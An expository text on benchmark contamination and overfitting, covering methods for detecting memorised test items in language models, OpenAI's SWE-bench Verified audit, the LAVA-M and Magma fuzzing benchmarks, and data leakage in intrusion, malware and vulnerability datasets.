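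If the benchmark is new to the model, the extra item shows it the format, vocabulary and style, which usually makes the next item easier to predict. A model that has trained on the benchmark has already learned these, so the extra text adds little and may disrupt its recall of the exact wording. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning of contamination and scores below 60% as no evidence of it.

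In the main experiment, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. The test classified whole datasets, which is easier than classifying single texts. The unseen datasets were also newer than the models' training data, so they differed from the seen ones in date and often in kind, the same weakness Das and colleagues found in earlier studies. A second experiment gives better evidence that training on a dataset raises its CoDeC score. When the researchers fine-tuned four models on both seen and unseen datasets, the score rose above 90% every time.

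But CoDeC cannot show which items the model trained on. Zarzecki and colleagues applied it to seen and unseen parts of four text collections, using four sizes of model, and it flagged all 32 combinations, including the 16 where the model had not seen the text. Zawalski and colleagues had similarly found that training a model on some MMLU questions also raised its CoDeC score on others it had not seen. This matters for benchmarks such as GSM8K, which come with a public training set. A developer may train on that set without breaking any rule, and CoDeC could then give a high score for test questions the model has never seen.

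A model's training can also make the method fail. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored above 99% on every dataset. Its training for chat and reasoning had made it poor at continuing ordinary text, and adding an example made this worse.

### Completion, recall and altered items

A tester who can see only a model's answers can give the model the beginning of a benchmark item and check whether it writes the rest. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) gave codegen-multi, a programming model, the first part of a corrected file from the bug collection Defects4J. The model wrote the next 12 lines exactly as they appear in the benchmark's solution. Reproducing a short or formulaic passage is weaker evidence, because a competent model might produce the same text without having seen it.

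Another probe is to give the model only an item's identifier, such as a task number, and ask for the item's text or solution. An identifier usually contains little information about the answer, so a long correct reply is strong evidence of memorisation. With either method, a model may fail the probe but still benefit from having seen the item. It might refuse to recite the text, or have memorised only enough to choose the right option in a multiple-choice question.

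Testers can also compare a model's scores on original and altered items, but a gap between them is not always a sign of memory. A *brittle* model loses accuracy when someone changes the surface of a problem, even if it has never seen the original. With p_m and p_g as the accuracies on memorised and unseen items, and primes marking the accuracies after the change, the gap is

f × (p_m − p_m′) + (1 − f) × (p_g − p_g′)

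If a fifth of a benchmark's items are memorised, and rewording lowers accuracy on them from 95% to 55% but doesn't change accuracy on the rest, overall accuracy falls by eight points. Clumsy rewording could cause the same fall in a model that has seen none of the items, for example from 70% to 62%.

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) includes results from such tests and treats a significantly lower score on paraphrased items as a sign of potential contamination. This interpretation needs evidence that the paraphrased items are no harder than the originals. Testers can have people solve both versions, as was done for GSM1k, and can use a model that finished training before the benchmark appeared as a control. If the control's score also falls by eight points, the new wording is a more likely cause than contamination. Several controls are better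 than one because some models are more sensitive to rewording than others.

### Defects4J and other bug benchmarks in 2024

The 2024 study by Ramos and colleagues shows how researchers can combine several methods, though it is now mainly of historical interest because its models are long out of date. Defects4J is a collection of real bugs from Java projects, first released in 2014. Ramos and colleagues compared it with newer benchmarks and with code from repositories created in 2024. They found that 80% of the projects in Defects4J were also in the Stack, a predecessor of the Stack v2 that many developers use for training.

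Next, they gave base models part of each corrected file and checked whether the next five tokens the model generated exactly matched the original, repeating this from many points in the file. The table shows how often the tokens matched. GitBug-Java is a benchmark that uses recent bugs to reduce contamination.

| Base model | Defects4J | GitBug-Java | New Java code |
|---|---|---|---|
| codegen-multi, 6 billion parameters | 82% | 55% | 48% |
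| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 64% | 53% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 51% | 45% | 41% |

Code is so regular that the models completed 41% to 53% of the sequences even in new files. The figures for different models are not directly comparable because each model family splits text into tokens differently. Within each row, however, Defects4J has the highest figure. For codegen-multi, it is 34 points above the figure for new code, a gap that is hard to explain without memorisation. For Llama 3.1, the gap is only 10 points. Exact matching can also miss recall, as when Llama 3.1 wrote the expected code but with a line break in the middle.

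Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that the new files may differ from the benchmark files in ways that make the new ones harder to predict. A corrected file is also nearly identical to the faulty one, so a model trained on only the faulty version could complete most of the corrected one. The study did not test whether the models could repair the bugs, so it cannot show how much memorisation added to their scores.

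### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and its solution must pass tests the model cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and select 500 sound ones, which became SWE-bench Verified. Developers then used it widely to compare new models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting its scores on the benchmark, because many tests were faulty and models had memorised some of the answers.

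The evidence on faulty tests is numerical. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, or 27.6%, choosing ones that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws:

- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of implementation and so rejected many correct solutions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.
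- In 5.1%, there were other problems.

These percentages apply only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because they were difficult for o3. They correspond to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. In its summary, OpenAI describes all 82 as having tests that reject correct solutions, but its fuller account also includes faulty descriptions. If all 82 were impossible to solve without outside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

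OpenAI gives examples of memorisation but no rate. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, using whatever prompts drew out the most detail. Because GPT-5 had the answers, a second model checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much, and people reviewed the strongest cases. OpenAI says all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks.

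The printed examples vary in how strongly they suggest that a model has seen the answer. Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier `django__django-11099` and returned the correct change to both affected lines, with the right line numbers. GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of the description. OpenAI says the model reproduced the exact fix, but the printed reply puts the new check too early in the function, before the code that looks for the username in a second place. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted the lines a fix had removed, along with the comment above them. Those lines were in the project's public code before the fix, so the model could have learned them without seeing the solution.

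When a benchmark's tests are faulty, a model that has memorised a project's history can pass a test that rejects an equally good solution from another model. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the Django web framework had added this parameter in about version 4.1. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it during training, but does not estimate how many points memorisation added to any model's score.

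OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of memorisation there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later withdrew that advice because of faulty tasks. Of 731 public tasks, an automated review flagged 200 (27.4%) as broken, and human engineers flagged 249 (34.1%).

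### What a negative result can establish

A test may find nothing because the benchmark is clean or because the test is too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to estimate what a test could have found. Let e be the difference between a detector's average scores for seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the scores for unseen items. With m items and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the smallest contaminated share that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

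2.49 / (e√m)

With e = 0.7, this is 11% of a 1,000-item benchmark and 36% of a 100-item one. A model could have memorised a tenth of the 1,000-item benchmark and still have a fair chance of escaping detection. If it answers 95% of memorised items correctly and 60% of the others, that tenth adds 3.5 percentage points to its score. The formula can also be too optimistic. When Shihab and colleagues used it to choose small samples for nine suitable trials, the tests detected contamination 1% to 74% of the time, not the intended 80%.

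The signal also depends on the type of exposure. In a separate experiment, they added four copies of each of 200 reading-comprehension items to a small model's training data. The average signal was 1.01 standard deviations for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with the words shuffled. The signal for the answer alone was indistinguishable from no exposure. Singh found that training on answers alone can raise scores, although he used far more repetitions. A test based on the probability of an item's text might therefore miss contamination that affects the result.

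A negative result is most useful when the testers have tried the same method on known contamination. Oren and colleagues conclude from experiments with planted copies that the public models they tested are unlikely to have trained on most of the benchmarks more than two to ten times. This conclusion applies only to copies in the published order. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions at random positions in the training data, and four copies of each raised the score of a model of similar size by about 15 points. The order test would probably have missed those copies.

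When a developer keeps a model's training data secret, outsiders usually cannot assemble matched sets of seen and unseen items, so they cannot estimate e. Without that estimate, a negative result does not rule out any particular amount of contamination. Zarzecki and colleagues tested three methods (dataset inference, a variant of it, and CoDeC) on 25 models, and the methods gave the right result in only 201 of 335 cases. The researchers recommend relying mainly on open records of the training data and using statistical tests as supporting evidence.

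## Bug-finding tools and the LAVA-M collection

Most traditional bug-finding tools do not learn from examples, so they have no training data that could contain test items. A fixed collection of bugs can still become less useful for testing these tools over time. LAVA-M is a set of 2,265 bugs that researchers planted in four small programs. In 2016, two leading tools found fewer than 2% of the bugs. By 2019, a new tool was finding nearly all of them within half an hour, although it had stored none of the answers.

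### Why published bugs go stale

A *fuzzer* looks for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and keeping those that make it crash. If it finds ten bugs in a web browser, nobody can tell what share it missed, because nobody knows how many bugs the browser has. To calculate that share, testers need ground truth, which here means a list of bugs known to be in the program, preferably with an input that triggers each one.

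In *LAVA*, Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016) explain why such lists were scarce. One team took about six months to document 14 real bugs thoroughly. Larger collections existed, including one of 86,864 artificial test programs, but each program was short and much simpler than ordinary software. Researchers therefore usually ran two tools on the same software and preferred the one that found more bugs, without knowing how many both had missed.

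Real bugs also stop being good test items once they are public. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues expected that developers had already tuned their tools to find published bugs, so a good score on those bugs would be weak evidence that a tool could find unknown ones. Unpublished bugs would avoid this problem, but exploitable ones sold for tens of thousands of dollars each.

The proposed solution was to make bugs so easy to produce that a collection would be "essentially disposable". Developers could use one batch as a development set, and evaluators could then compare the finished tools on another.

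### How LAVA plants a bug

LAVA, short for Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition, edits the source code of programs written in C. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the program on an ordinary input file and tracks where each byte of the file goes. It looks for bytes that the program reads but barely uses, so that changing them would not change what the program does next.
2. It finds a later point in the same run where the program passes a memory address or a length to a function, for example to copy a block of data.
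3. It adds code that carries the unused bytes to that point and uses them to corrupt the address or length, but only if they equal a particular trigger value.
4. It compiles the altered program, writes the trigger value into the input file and checks that the program crashes.

One of the altered programs is `file`, which identifies file types. It works normally unless the first four bytes of its input are "lava", in which case it uses a bad address and crashes. Four bytes can take 2³² values, about 4.3 billion, so an ordinary file will almost never trigger the bug.

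Many candidate bugs fail the fourth step. When Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tested 2,000 random candidates in each of four programs, between 9.6% and 53.2% worked. But there were so many candidates, over a million in one program, that the researchers estimated the four programs could hold almost 400,000 working bugs.

LAVA's developers argued that its bugs were realistic because a tool has to get through a real program's code to reach them. They acknowledged that LAVA could plant only one broad type of bug, in which a program reads or writes outside the proper area of memory, and doubted that it would ever produce logic errors or encryption flaws.

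Another limitation was that the difficulty of finding a bug lay largely in guessing the value that triggered it. In a first experiment, the researchers made copies of `file` with one bug each and varied how many values would trigger the bug. In five hours per bug, a fuzzer found none of the 12 bugs that required one exact value, but it found 79% of those that accepted any of about two million values.

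A trigger is also easier to find if the program compares its four bytes one at a time, because a fuzzer that detects when an input reaches new code can then guess each byte separately, in at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues therefore recommended a variety of triggers for any full-scale evaluation. But when they planted many bugs in the same program, different types interfered with one another, so every bug in LAVA-M is triggered by one exact four-byte value.

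### From 41 bugs to more than 100%

LAVA-M consists of altered versions of the Linux utilities `uniq`, `base64`, `md5sum` and `who`. Of its 2,265 bugs, 2,136 are in `who`, because it reads a file format with many unused fields. In 2016 Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues ran two leading tools, which they did not name, for five hours on each program. One was a fuzzer. The other used *symbolic execution*, which treats the input as a set of unknowns and solves for values that would send the program down a chosen path. The fuzzer found 16 bugs and the symbolic execution tool found 27. Both tools found two of the same bugs, so together they found 41, or 1.8% of the total.

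The table shows how later tools did. The figures come from each tool's own paper, so the computers and running times differ.

| Tool | `uniq` (28 listed bugs) | `base64` (44) | `md5sum` (57) | `who` (2,136) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer, 2016 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Symbolic execution, 2016 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| VUzzer | 27 | 17 | no result | 50 |
| Steelix | 7 | 43 | 28 | 194 |
| T-Fuzz | 26 | 43 | 49 | 63 |
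| Angora | 29 | 48 | 57 | 1,541 |
| REDQUEEN | 29 | 48 | 61 | 2,462 |

Chen and Chen (2018) write in *Angora* that their fuzzer found almost all the injected bugs, which is true of the three smaller sets but not of `who`. Angora found 1,541 bugs in `who`, of which 98 were not on the official list. The other 1,443 were 68% of the 2,136 listed bugs, and more than seven times as many as any earlier tool had found there.

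Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues report in *REDQUEEN* (2019) that their tool of the same name triggered 2,263 of the listed bugs and 337 unlisted ones, for a total of 2,600, or 115% of the listed number. One of LAVA-M's creators confirmed the unlisted finds. The score can exceed 100% because the list includes only the injected bugs that LAVA's developers had managed to trigger themselves, and those that failed this check remained in the programs. The collection therefore has at least 2,602 bugs that can be triggered, and nobody knew the true total when the first scores came out.

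REDQUEEN relies on programs' frequent comparisons of part of their input with a fixed value. It runs the program once and records both sides of every comparison. If one side matches some bytes in the input, REDQUEEN replaces those bytes with the other side and runs the program again. For a LAVA-M bug, this copies the trigger value from the comparison into the file. In a typical run, REDQUEEN passed the official bug total for `who` in under five minutes and for `md5sum`, the slowest program, in 25 minutes.

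### An ordinary fuzzer with a list of constants

In March 2018, before REDQUEEN appeared, Dolan-Gavitt (2018), one of LAVA's creators, concluded in *Of Bugs and Baselines* that the collection's "shelf life" was nearly over. He tested a much simpler method with AFL, a popular free fuzzer. AFL can take a *dictionary*, a list of values to insert into its test inputs. He used a short script to collect the text strings and numerical constants in each compiled program. A program must contain a trigger value to compare input with it, so the dictionary included the triggers.

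The starting file for `who` in 2016 was 768 bytes long. Trying every four-byte value at every position would take about 3.3 trillion runs, whereas trying a dictionary of 2,000 constants at every position would take about 1.5 million. AFL does not search this systematically, but the dictionary removes most of the guessing.

After an hour per program, AFL with a dictionary did at least as well as every published tool except Angora, and it found nearly all the bugs in the three smaller programs. For `who`, Dolan-Gavitt also tried other adjustments and ran the fuzzers for 24 hours. In discussing the chart, he says the combined techniques found 93.7% of the bugs, which would be about 2,000, but in the post's conclusion he gives 1,731, or 81%. He doesn't explain the difference, though the higher figure may combine the bugs found by several configurations and the lower one may come from a single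 configuration. Both figures exceed Angora's, although Angora ran for only 45 minutes. Dolan-Gavitt ran each configuration once, and a fuzzer's results vary by chance from run to run.

### Which part of Angora did the work

The dictionary result made it unclear how much Angora's more elaborate methods had contributed. One of its main new ideas was to use *gradient descent*, a machine-learning technique, to pass a program's checks. The fuzzer treats each check as a function of the input and changes the input step by step in the direction that brings the check closer to passing.

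Zeller, Just and Greshake (2019), in *When Results Are All That Matters*, examined Angora's published code and found that gradient descent did no better than random search on LAVA-M. In almost every case, the first input already passed the check, because Angora had built it by copying the trigger value from the comparison. When they started from a random input instead, random search did worse.

They also criticised the experiment that Chen and Chen had used to show the value of gradient descent. The experiment compared search methods only on checks that AFL had failed to pass. AFL changes inputs at random, so this excluded the checks that random search could easily pass. Angora's gradient descent also included the copying step, so it could hardly do worse than its closest competitor, random search with copying.

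Angora's developers agreed about the copying, replying that if a fuzzer can put the trigger value in the right place, "then obviously the fuzzer can solve the constraint immediately." They maintained that gradient descent helps with other kinds of check. Zeller and colleagues called gradient descent promising but considered its advantage unproven. The developers also said they had not rigorously tested the numerical settings in their code, such as a limit of 376 attempts per check. They did not supply the version behind the published results, so the reanalysis applies to a later version, which they said performed similarly or better.

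The limit of 376 is weak evidence against deliberate tuning to LAVA-M. Zeller and colleagues found that gradient descent succeeded within 50 attempts or not at all, so a lower limit should have raised the score. Their complaint was mainly about attribution. They argued in a follow-up post that research should establish which technique works, how, and under what circumstances, and that this can't be determined from a high total when a tool combines several techniques.

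### A shared pattern instead of stored answers

AFL's dictionary, Angora and REDQUEEN all obtain the trigger from the program under test, not from a memorised list of LAVA-M's bugs. Their methods work well on a pattern that every bug in the collection shares. If someone planted 2,000 new bugs of the same kind in `who` with different triggers, the tools should find about as many as before.

Unlike gains from adaptive overfitting, these tools' gains would carry over to a hidden version of LAVA-M, so only a different kind of bug could reveal the problem, not new bugs from the same generator. In *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks*, Paaßen and Davi (2026) use "overfitting" more broadly, for a tool that does disproportionately well on one test set, and call LAVA-M the most prominent case among fuzzers.

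The pattern does occur in real software. Many file formats begin with a fixed sequence of bytes, and a fuzzer that cannot produce it never gets past the first check. REDQUEEN found 65 new bugs in real programs and operating-system drivers, and Angora found 175 in five programs. Copying values from comparisons is therefore useful, but LAVA-M tests little else, so results on it overstate the technique's importance.

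Aschermann and colleagues' own results suggest by how much. On the three LAVA-M programs for which VUzzer had a result, REDQUEEN found 27 times as many bugs as VUzzer. To check that they had not fitted REDQUEEN to particular targets, they also tried it on 54 programs written for the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA's contest for automated hacking systems. It crashed 31 of them and VUzzer crashed 25. The second test counts programs instead of bugs, so no tool could have beaten VUzzer by a factor of 27, but REDQUEEN's advantage there was clearly modest.

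### New bugs every month

The LAVA team had always meant to replace its bugs regularly. *Rode0day* (Fasano, 2019) describes a monthly contest that began in May 2018. In its first year, the organisers planted thousands of new bugs in more than 50 programs and evaluated 35 bug-finders. They made new bugs for each month's contest, so nobody could study them beforehand.

The organisers also made some of the triggers more complicated. Instead of comparing four bytes with a constant C, a program might take three separate values from the input and check whether

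x × y − z = C

But a tool that solves equations can set x and y to zero, which leaves −z = C and makes the bug about as easy to find as the old kind. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) saw several fuzzers do this in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*. Angora typically found one such bug in less than two minutes, while AFL found it only in the week-long runs, after about three days.

Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on LAVA-M and 16 Rode0day programs, using 733,000 hours of processor time. Most LAVA-M bugs were no longer difficult, and the easier group typically took about a minute to find. The easier Rode0day bugs took about four minutes and the harder ones about three hours, still a short time for a fuzzer that may run for days. The monthly contest had replaced the individual answers but kept the pattern that made them easy to find, and a dictionary of constants remained very effective.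 On one set of 861 Rode0day bugs, AFL found 15 without the dictionary and 655 with it.

### AutoCTF and the price of a handmade challenge

The same team tried replacing the bugs in a capture-the-flag contest, where human players break into deliberately vulnerable programs to retrieve a hidden string. Contestants often publish their solutions afterwards, so organisers can rarely reuse a challenge. In *AutoCTF*, Hulin, Davis and colleagues estimate the cost of a new challenge from a Cyber Grand Challenge contract, under which DARPA paid one company $1.9 million for 121 challenges, or about $15,000 each.

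AutoCTF, which ran for a week in May 2017, used only two base programs, of 239 and 364 lines. The organisers released four versions of each with different vulnerabilities, half planted by LAVA and half by people. Making a challenge with LAVA took about an hour, including basic checks. Confirming that a player could exploit the bug, and not just crash the program, took several more hours of human work. Planting a bug by hand took from a few tens of minutes to several hours, so reusing the base programs probably saved much of the time.

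Reuse also carries a risk, because a player who compares two versions of a program can see what changed, which may reveal the vulnerability. Hulin and colleagues therefore added decoy bugs that crash the program but cannot be exploited. In interviews afterwards, players said the trigger comparisons stood out as artificial. Most also recognised the decoys easily, though at least one player got stuck on them.

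Players who know a program from earlier rounds have an advantage even after its bugs are replaced. The winning team solved four challenges, three of them based on the same program, and its members said they had already put a lot of work into understanding that program. This advantage may be acceptable for training, since security researchers also study the same software for years, but it complicates comparisons between new and returning players. Only three teams solved anything, so the event is better evidence about costs than about scores.

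### Eight fuzzers and 50 real bugs

Three of the programs in Bundt and colleagues' experiments also had at least 50 publicly reported real bugs between them: 28 in the network tool tcpdump, 18 in the database SQLite and 4 in `file`. The eight fuzzers found hundreds of injected bugs but none of these real ones.

The zero understates the fuzzers' ability, because many of the real bugs were practically impossible to find in this set-up. Most require a memory checker to turn a subtle error into a visible crash, and the researchers had not switched one on. The researchers had triggering inputs for 17 of the tcpdump bugs, but all 17 also need command-line options that the fuzzers did not use. The clearest misses are two bugs in `file` that needed no memory checker. In a later experiment, improved versions of two of the fuzzers found three of the four bugs in `file`, but only occasionally and never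 more than one in a 24-hour run.

The locations of the bugs are better evidence that injected bugs differ from real ones. Bundt and colleagues mapped the code that fuzzers usually reached within an hour. Of 204 injected bugs in the same three programs, 172 were at most one step from that code in the program's flow. To reach either of the two real bugs in `file`, a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions outside the mapped code. For SQLite, inputs that trigger the known bugs pass through 10,454 blocks of code, 34% of which no fuzzer ever reached.

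LAVA's method explains the pattern. LAVA has to run the program on an ordinary input to find unused bytes, so it can plant bugs only along the path the program takes on that input. A fuzzer starts from the same sort of input and so begins close to the bug. Finding LAVA's bugs is therefore weak evidence that a fuzzer can find bugs far from its starting point, although Aschermann and colleagues had taken REDQUEEN's LAVA-M score as a sign that it could.

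The real bugs are also an atypical sample. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been testing `file` for years before the experiment, so the easy bugs had probably gone. Newly injected bugs are easier to find than those that survive in heavily tested software, but they may not be easier to find than bugs in a program that nobody has tested. Bundt and colleagues still consider injected bugs useful, because they take little effort to create and researchers can use them to see which obstacles stop a particular tool. However, they recommend that researchers stop using LAVA-M and the easiest Rode0day programs to compare fuzzers.

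### Real bugs in current programs

For *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) instead collected 118 real bugs that developers had already fixed and put them back by hand into the latest versions of seven widely used programs and libraries, including SQLite, PHP and the encryption library OpenSSL. Next to each bug, they added a small check that records when a fuzzer reaches the faulty code and when an input meets the conditions for the fault. They wrote the checks without branches, because many fuzzers search for new branches and would otherwise be steered towards the bugs.

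One bug in the image library libpng shows how a real trigger can differ from LAVA's. The library multiplies an image's width by three, for the colour channels, and adds one. If the width is 1,431,655,765, the result is 2³², which wraps round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the library then divides by zero. Much like a LAVA-M bug, this one requires an exact value, but that value appears nowhere in the program, so a dictionary of the program's constants would not include it.

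Hazimeh and colleagues ran the same seven fuzzers on Magma and LAVA-M. The LAVA-M column gives the number of different bugs each fuzzer found in ten 24-hour runs per program.

| Fuzzer | LAVA-M bugs | Result on Magma's seven programs |
|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 936 | Similar to AFL on most, best on one |
| honggfuzz | 825 | Among the best on at least three |
| AFL | 5 | Similar to AFL++ on most |
| FairFuzz | 5 | Clearly worse on three |
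| SymCC-AFL | 4 | Similar to AFL on most |
| MOpt-AFL | 3 | Among the best on three, and best overall in week-long runs |
| AFLFast | 2 | Similar to AFL on most |

AFL++ found 187 times as many LAVA-M bugs as AFL, yet the two performed about equally on most of Magma. MOpt-AFL found three LAVA-M bugs but was the most successful fuzzer on Magma in week-long runs. A different kind of bug changed the ranking of fuzzers a great deal, whereas new images had barely changed the ranking of image-recognition systems. Hazimeh and colleagues attribute the LAVA-M scores to a bias towards fuzzers that can detect trigger values. They also found that LAVA's additions made up almost 95% of the code in the altered `who`, so a fuzzer working on it mostly explored the benchmark's own code.

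Magma has less complete ground truth than LAVA-M. Only 54 of its 118 bugs came with an input that triggers them, and later changes to the programs may have made some of the others impossible to trigger. In the 24-hour runs, the seven fuzzers together triggered 43 bugs, and no single fuzzer triggered more than 37.

Magma's bugs are also public, so they can become less useful as a test over time, as Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues described in 2016. Hazimeh and colleagues acknowledged that developers could overfit to a fixed collection and proposed adding new bugs and updating the programs, although the old bugs have to be adapted by hand whenever the programs change. Adding bugs seemed feasible, since two undergraduates without security experience had added over 60 in one semester. But Paaßen and Davi report that Magma has not been updated since 2022 and that few later studies have adopted it.

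Paaßen and Davi recommend that new evaluations use a varied set of real programs and run each fuzzer on each program 30 times, for 24 hours each time. They suggest keeping some programs from earlier studies and replacing at least some of the others. This allows comparison with earlier results and makes it harder to tune a tool to the whole set. To check a tool for overfitting, they advise testing it on a different, varied set of randomly chosen programs.

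Paaßen and Davi also propose a measure that needs no list of bugs, though it works only for the programming language Rust. Rust's compiler prevents most memory errors except in sections the programmer has marked "unsafe", so they measure how many of those sections a fuzzer reaches and how quickly. Anyone with the source code can see these sections, so there is no hidden answer to leak, and researchers can use the latest version of any suitable program. Paaßen and Davi tested three fuzzers on 20 Rust projects, and none was best on all of them.

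However, a fuzzer can reach risky code without finding a bug in it. In Magma, every fuzzer reached one OpenSSL bug within about ten seconds, but some took up to 20 hours on average to trigger it.

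## Security tests built from published vulnerabilities and solved challenges

Many security tools learn from past bugs, though fuzzers mostly do not. Researchers train classifiers to recognise network attacks, malicious apps and faulty code, and they test language-model agents on hacking tasks. Much of the training and test material comes from public records of past attacks and repairs, which often include the answers.

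### Repeated records in KDD Cup 99

KDD Cup 99 is a collection of network connections, each labelled as normal or as an attack. A dataset guide from FKIE, a German research institute, traces it to a 1998 DARPA programme that recorded nine weeks of synthetic traffic. In 2009, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues described it in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* as the most widely used dataset for testing systems meant to detect new kinds of attack. They also found two faults in it that made those tests very poor, and proposed a corrected selection of the records called NSL-KDD.

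One fault was that the data contained many duplicate records. According to IEEE's *nsl kdd*, removing them eliminated more than 93% of the attack records in the training portion and about 75% of all records in the test portion. Most of the duplicates were common attacks that flood a network with traffic, while the rarer and more damaging break-ins appeared only a handful of times.

Duplicate test records distort a score even if no test record appears in the training data. Suppose a test has 400 records, of which 301 are copies of one attack and the other 99 are all different. A detector that recognises the repeated attack and 50 of the others scores 88%. With the duplicates removed, it scores 51%. Duplicates in the training data increase the distortion by biasing the detector towards the same common attacks.

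A dataset can still contain easy records after its duplicates are removed. The University of New Brunswick, which hosts NSL-KDD, describes a further check that counted how many of 21 trained classifiers labelled each record correctly. A record that all 21 label correctly cannot be used to tell which classifier is best.

### Malware detectors trained on the future

Arp and colleagues, in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, use "data snooping" for cases where test data, or other information unavailable in real use, affects training. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found snooping at least partly present in 73%. When they surveyed the papers' authors, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that snooping is easy to avoid.

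A random split is a common cause of overlap between training and test data. Malicious programs come in families of close relatives, so a random split usually puts some members of a family in the training set and others in the test set. A detector in real use also has to deal with families that appeared after it was trained.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, measured the difference on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They tested two well-known detectors, Drebin and a neural-network version called DeepDrebin. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malware caught):

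F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The random arrangement split the apps into ten parts and used each part for testing after training on the other nine. The time-ordered arrangement used apps from 2014 for training and apps from 2015 to 2018 for testing.

| Arrangement | Malware in training and test | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 90% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Random split | 10% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
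| Time-ordered split | 10% | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The first two rows show the effect of an unrealistic share of malware. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless apps. If 10% of the apps are malicious, its precision is 64% and its F1 score is 0.71. If 90% are malicious, the same detector's F1 score rises to 0.89 because fewer harmless apps are left to trigger false alarms.

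Kan and colleagues propose three rules:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use.

The second rule matters because Android keeps changing. If the malicious apps are mostly old and the harmless ones mostly new, a detector can separate them by the system features they use, without learning what makes an app malicious.

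Inflation in the random test explains only part of the fall from 0.85 to 0.47. Malware changed over the four years, and Kan and colleagues did not retrain the detectors during that time, although a security company would have. The time-ordered detectors also learned from only one year of apps, while those in the random test learned from nine-tenths of five years' worth. A random split fairly tests whether a detector recognises further variants of malware in its training data, but the result is misleading when quoted as performance on future malware.

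### Clues that work only inside the collection

A detector can also score well by learning how researchers assembled the data. AndroZoo, an archive of Android apps, gets about 80% of its harmless apps from Google Play but most of its malicious ones from Chinese app stores. Arp and colleagues trained the Drebin detector on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from the Chinese stores, then repeated the experiment with both kinds from Google Play. The share of malware it caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was a web address, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because there were ten harmless apps for every malicious one.

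They found something similar in recorded traffic from Mirai, malicious software that takes over household devices. All normal activity in the recording seems to stop when the attack begins, after 74 minutes. A simple rule that only counted packets in each ten-second window outperformed Kitsune, an elaborate system of neural networks, at low false-alarm rates.

Programs that try to identify who wrote a piece of code can also use personal habits as clues. Researchers had tested such programs on entries to Google's Code Jam contest, where contestants often paste the same personal template into every entry, including parts they never use. When Arp and colleagues removed the unused code from the test entries, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. After retraining on entries without the unused code, their accuracy was only 6% to 7% below its original level, so the methods could also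 learn real differences in style.

These systems exploited a pattern shared by the whole collection, as with the trigger values in LAVA-M, so none of them had to memorise a test item. New items gathered in the same way would have contained the pattern too.

### Collections of vulnerable code

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. Many vulnerabilities have an entry in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and open-source projects publish the code changes that fix them. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) describes how researchers moved from artificial examples to collections built from these records. The usual method is to find a change that fixes a vulnerability, then label every function it altered as vulnerable before the change and safe after it. (A function is a named section of a program that does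 one job.)

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, searched four such collections for functions that were identical once spacing was ignored. In CVEfixes, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training set. The figure was 12.7% for BigVul, one of the two most popular collections, and 3.3% for DiverseVul, whose makers had removed duplicates but missed those with different spacing.

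Random splits also cause subtler leaks. Developers often fix the same mistake in several functions at once, and a random split can put some of those functions in training and others in the test. It can also put the fixed version of a function in training and the vulnerable version in the test.

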